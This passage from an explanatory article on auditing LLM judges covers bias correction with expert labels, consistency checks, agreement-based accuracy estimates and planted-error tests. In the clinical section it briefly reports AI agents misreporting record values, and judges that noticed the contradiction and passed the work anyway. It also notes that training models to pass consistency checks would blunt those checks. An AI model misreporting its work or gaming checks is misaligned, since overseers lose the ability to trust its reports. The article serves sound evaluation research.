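The judge's 10,000 verdicts add little precision. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the experts' labels alone. Having experts check 45 more answers would have reduced the margin as much. A refined version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the experts' labels poorly. With the best weight for this example, the verdicts add as much precision as about 85 extra expert labels.

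Older corrections estimate the judge's error rates on good and bad work separately. Prediction-powered inference needs only the average difference between judge and experts, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. It works even with a very bad judge, because the sample labeled by experts measures the bias whatever its cause. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations. The method stayed valid when the judges were biased, when the correlation between their errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items. Judge quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

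The sample the experts check has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If they check only the answers that look suspicious, the measured bias won't apply to the rest. Any mistakes the experts make also carry over into the corrected average.

The company also needs new expert labels for each model it evaluates, because a judge's error rates can change from one AI agent to the next. Li's audit of coding judges found such changes, and *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against applying error rates measured on one agent to another.

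With these precautions, the method gives a trustworthy average for the chatbot and shows how lenient the judge is overall. But it can't identify which of the judge's 10,000 verdicts are wrong, so it is of little use for a reward model, where training uses the individual scores.

### Why the saving is at most a factor of two

Dorner and colleagues proved that, for pass/fail scores, corrections of this kind can at most double the effective number of trusted labels if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers are. With 200 expert labels, even a million verdicts from such a judge would give no more precision than 400 expert labels alone.

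Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that grades no more accurately than the model answers makes at least 10 mistakes. If it catches all 10 wrong answers, it must also fail at least 10 right ones. If it catches only six, it has missed four, so it must also fail at least six right ones. In every case, at least half of the answers it fails are right, so a "fail" from this judge is no better than a coin flip as evidence that an answer is wrong.

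The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance left for the experts to resolve. Without the judge, that variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the judge's best case, the 80 answers it passes are all right and have no variance, while the 20 it fails are half right and half wrong, with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average over all 100 answers is 0.05. The experts then need 50 labels for every 90 they would have needed without the judge, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. This factor approaches 2 as wrong answers become rarer.

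A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving, because a program that passes everything would agree with the experts on 90% of this model's answers.

In practice, the saving in labels is often much less than a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several judges on MMLU and MT-Bench. With pass/fail verdicts, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges give probabilities increased the saving, but it stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

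A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four. This is possible for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. But the newest models are often at least as good as the judges available to grade them, so their auditors should still plan for a similar number of expert labels. The same limit applies when crowd workers replace the judge as a cheap source of verdicts.

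### Checking for contradictions

An auditor can put an upper limit on a judge's accuracy without knowing which answers are better, by showing it each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, unless the answers are equally good. Without such ties, a judge that reverses itself on 20 of 100 pairs has made at least 20 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so its accuracy can't be above 90%.

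*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones reversed themselves less often but still did so. An even simpler test, in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), gives the judge two identical answers and checks whether it prefers one.

A judge that compares three or more answers in pairs can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures this by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which is one in this example. Auditors should check the results for each item as well as the average, because *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found far more inconsistency on individual documents than the averages suggested.

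Probabilities allow more checks. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance must give it a 40% chance of not happening. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and raises taxes must be 20%.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) tested whether contradictions predict bad forecasts. They asked AI forecasters groups of related questions and applied ten logical checks. They measured inconsistency partly by how much a bettor could win for certain. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning, a bettor can sell it a 60-cent ticket for each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

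The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the squared error of its forecasts, on questions that had since resolved. In the table, a high positive correlation means the less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
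| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, and better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge test did (0.55 and 0.38). Negation, the simplest check, was useful on one set but misleading on the other. These correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, several of them based on the same model, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the conditional probability check's success because its results were strong on both sets.

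Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o mini that answered several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to reduce contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster can also pass several of the checks, including negation, by answering 50% to everything. Consistency would therefore become a less useful warning sign if developers trained models to pass the checks.

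A judge can also give almost the same scores every time and still be unreliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 short responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with humans | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

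Nine people had scored the same responses, with an average correlation of 0.967 between their scores. This is unusually high for ratings of writing and reasoning, so the human scores may be less independent than they appear. The study also tested only repetition, not logical consistency, and stronger judges might do better. But it confirms that repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy, as Norman and colleagues found with a judge that reliably repeated its position bias.

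Disagreements between judges also limit how accurate the judges can be. If two judges disagree on 30 of 100 pass/fail items, exactly one of them is wrong on each, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this reasoning to build a warning system that works out which accuracies are logically compatible with the judges' verdicts. The system doesn't assume that the judges make independent mistakes, but it can't detect a mistake that all of them make, because they don't disagree about it.

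### Estimating accuracy from agreement

If judges do make independent mistakes, an auditor can go further and estimate how accurate each one is. Take three judges that give pass/fail verdicts and are equally accurate on good and bad work. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be their accuracies, and let A₁₂ be how often judges 1 and 2 agree. For independent mistakes, the agreement formula simplifies to:

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

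The other two pairs give matching equations, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. Write M₁₂ for 2A₁₂ − 1, and likewise for the other pairs. The solution for judge 1 is:

2a₁ − 1 = √(M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃)

*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses a formula of this kind to combine noisy sources of labels. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives M₁₂ = 0.48, M₁₃ = 0.32 and M₂₃ = 0.24. The square root of M₁₂M₁₃/M₂₃ is 0.8, so judge 1 is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

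The square root could also be −0.8, which would make judge 1 only 10% accurate. Three judges that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as these three do. The auditor therefore has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, applies the same idea to any number of raters and allows each rater separate error rates for good and bad work. The software typically starts from the majority vote on each item and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the likely verdicts, giving more weight to the raters that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Medical researchers use similar methods, called latent class analysis, to evaluate diagnostic tests when none is fully reliable.

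These methods can work well. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proved that its version converges on the true accuracies as the number of items grows, if mistakes are independent. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints, such as that one item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. Its estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracies on four datasets.

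### How shared mistakes break the estimate

Suppose judge 1 is 90% accurate and judges 2 and 3 are each 80% accurate. Judge 1's mistakes are independent of the others', but judges 2 and 3 come from the same company and share 16 of the 20 mistakes each makes per 100 items.

| | True accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 76% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 96% |
| Judge 3 | 80% | 96% |

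Judges 2 and 3 agree on 92% of items, and each agrees with judge 1 on 74%. The formula attributes the high agreement between judges 2 and 3 to accuracy, so it ranks judge 1, the best judge, last. More items wouldn't help, because three independent judges with the estimated accuracies would produce the same agreement rates. With four or more judges, there are more agreement rates than accuracies to estimate, so an auditor can sometimes tell that no set of independent judges fits the data.

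Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for real judges. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority label from 100 human annotators. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

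k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the judges were independent.

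The panel's majority was right on 72% of items, about the same as its best member, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy, even when Kohli gave them the correct labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared mistakes may be annotator errors or items with more than one reasonable label. The judges could still share a misreading that no weighting of their votes would remove.

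*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that medical tests may share mistakes because two of them measure the same substance in the blood, or because all of them miss mild cases. AI judges may likewise share mistakes because they learned from similar text, or because some items are hard for all of them. An auditor can make it more plausible that errors are independent by combining raters that work differently, such as a judge model, a program that runs the code and a human reviewer.

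Even a flawed agreement model may be better than trusting one imperfect rater completely. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but treating an imperfect test as always right was much worse. But without good reason to assume independence, an auditor can't use an agreement model to prove that any judge is accurate or inaccurate. A judge that often disagrees with the others is worth checking, but it could be the most accurate of them.

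Close comparisons are especially risky without labels. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, used a second model to predict where a classifier would fail, then ranked 15 cities or product categories by the classifier's predicted accuracy on each. The rankings were more reliable when the true differences were large and when the predicted failures matched the real ones, which an auditor can't confirm without labels.

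### Planting errors

An auditor can also create items with known correct verdicts by inserting errors into verified work, then check whether the judge detects them. The judge should grade the originals as well, since a judge that rejects everything would reject every altered item.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested six judges on AI agents that look up test results and order treatments in simulated health records. Ghafouri started with 193 verified records of their work, 137 from real agent runs and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one error each, such as a dose ten times too high or an order for the wrong patient. Each judge's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged.

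Judges given only the agent's final answer scored about zero on errors that left the answer unchanged, although they flagged 56% of the correct records. Judges given every step and the data behind it scored 0.75 overall. They scored 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 when an agent misreported a value from the record. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record, but the judges passed the work anyway, which a detection rate alone wouldn't show.

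The false alarm rate matters too, because real errors may be rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of real records contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

Judges often miss planted errors in other fields. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a program that checked research claims against recorded evidence found all 553 planted faults. A judge with the same evidence found 61.8% of them, and one that also had a calculator found 57.7%. Programs also miss some kinds of error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 60 conceptual errors in engineering solutions by misstating a rule or formula without changing any numbers. None of its automatic checks found any of them, and its four judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

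People also miss many planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to hundreds of peer reviewers. The reviewers found about three of the nine on average. A judge that misses half the planted errors could still be better than the human reviewer it replaces.

### Planted errors and natural errors

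A judge's high score on planted errors is a poor guide to how many natural errors it will find. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that their company uses to withhold doubtful answers to database questions. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers. The system withheld every answer with an error of the four kinds that fixed rules check for, and 70% to 90% of the answers with errors that a judge model checks for.

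It withheld only 43.7% of the answers the model got wrong, along with 35.7% of the right ones. A model labeled the answers right or wrong, so these figures are uncertain. But the gap is large, and the result reflects poorly on the company's own product.

One reason for the gap is that the researchers planted exactly the errors the system was designed to catch. Another is that natural errors often come from a misunderstanding that affects the whole answer. The model answered each question five times, and for about two thirds of the natural errors, at least three attempts gave the same wrong result. A judge with similar training may misread the question in the same way. Planted errors usually don't come from such a misunderstanding, so the test leaves out many of the mistakes that a judge and a model are likely to share.

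A planted error can also contradict the text around it. If an auditor changes one number in a report and leaves the conclusion unchanged, the judge can detect the error from the mismatch. Venkat and Anjali reduced this problem by having the model rewrite its answer to fit the altered query.

Planted errors can be harder to find than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The programmers had to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than a set of natural bugs, and more serious on average. But the natural set contained only bugs that a human rater had already noticed, and any collection of known natural errors similarly leaves out the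 ones nobody has found.

Training shows a similar difference between artificial and natural errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma and Llama models trained to correct artificial errors did more than 40 percentage points worse on errors they had made themselves. Correcting one's own work differs from judging someone else's, but the result is another reason not to assume that skill at finding artificial errors carries over to natural ones.

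An auditor therefore can't use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a judge has missed. Suppose a judge finds 80% of planted errors and 40 real ones in a batch of reports. If it also finds 80% of real errors, the batch contains 50 and the judge has missed 10. If it finds only 40% of real errors, the batch contains 100 and the judge has missed 60.

A judge that misses a planted error has still certainly made a mistake, as long as the change really made the work wrong. This makes the method useful for rejecting bad judges before paying experts to check a random sample of the better ones' verdicts. It works less well for subjective questions. An auditor can plant a wrong name in a eulogy and expect everyone to call it an error, but can't count on every reader to agree that a change made the eulogy less moving.
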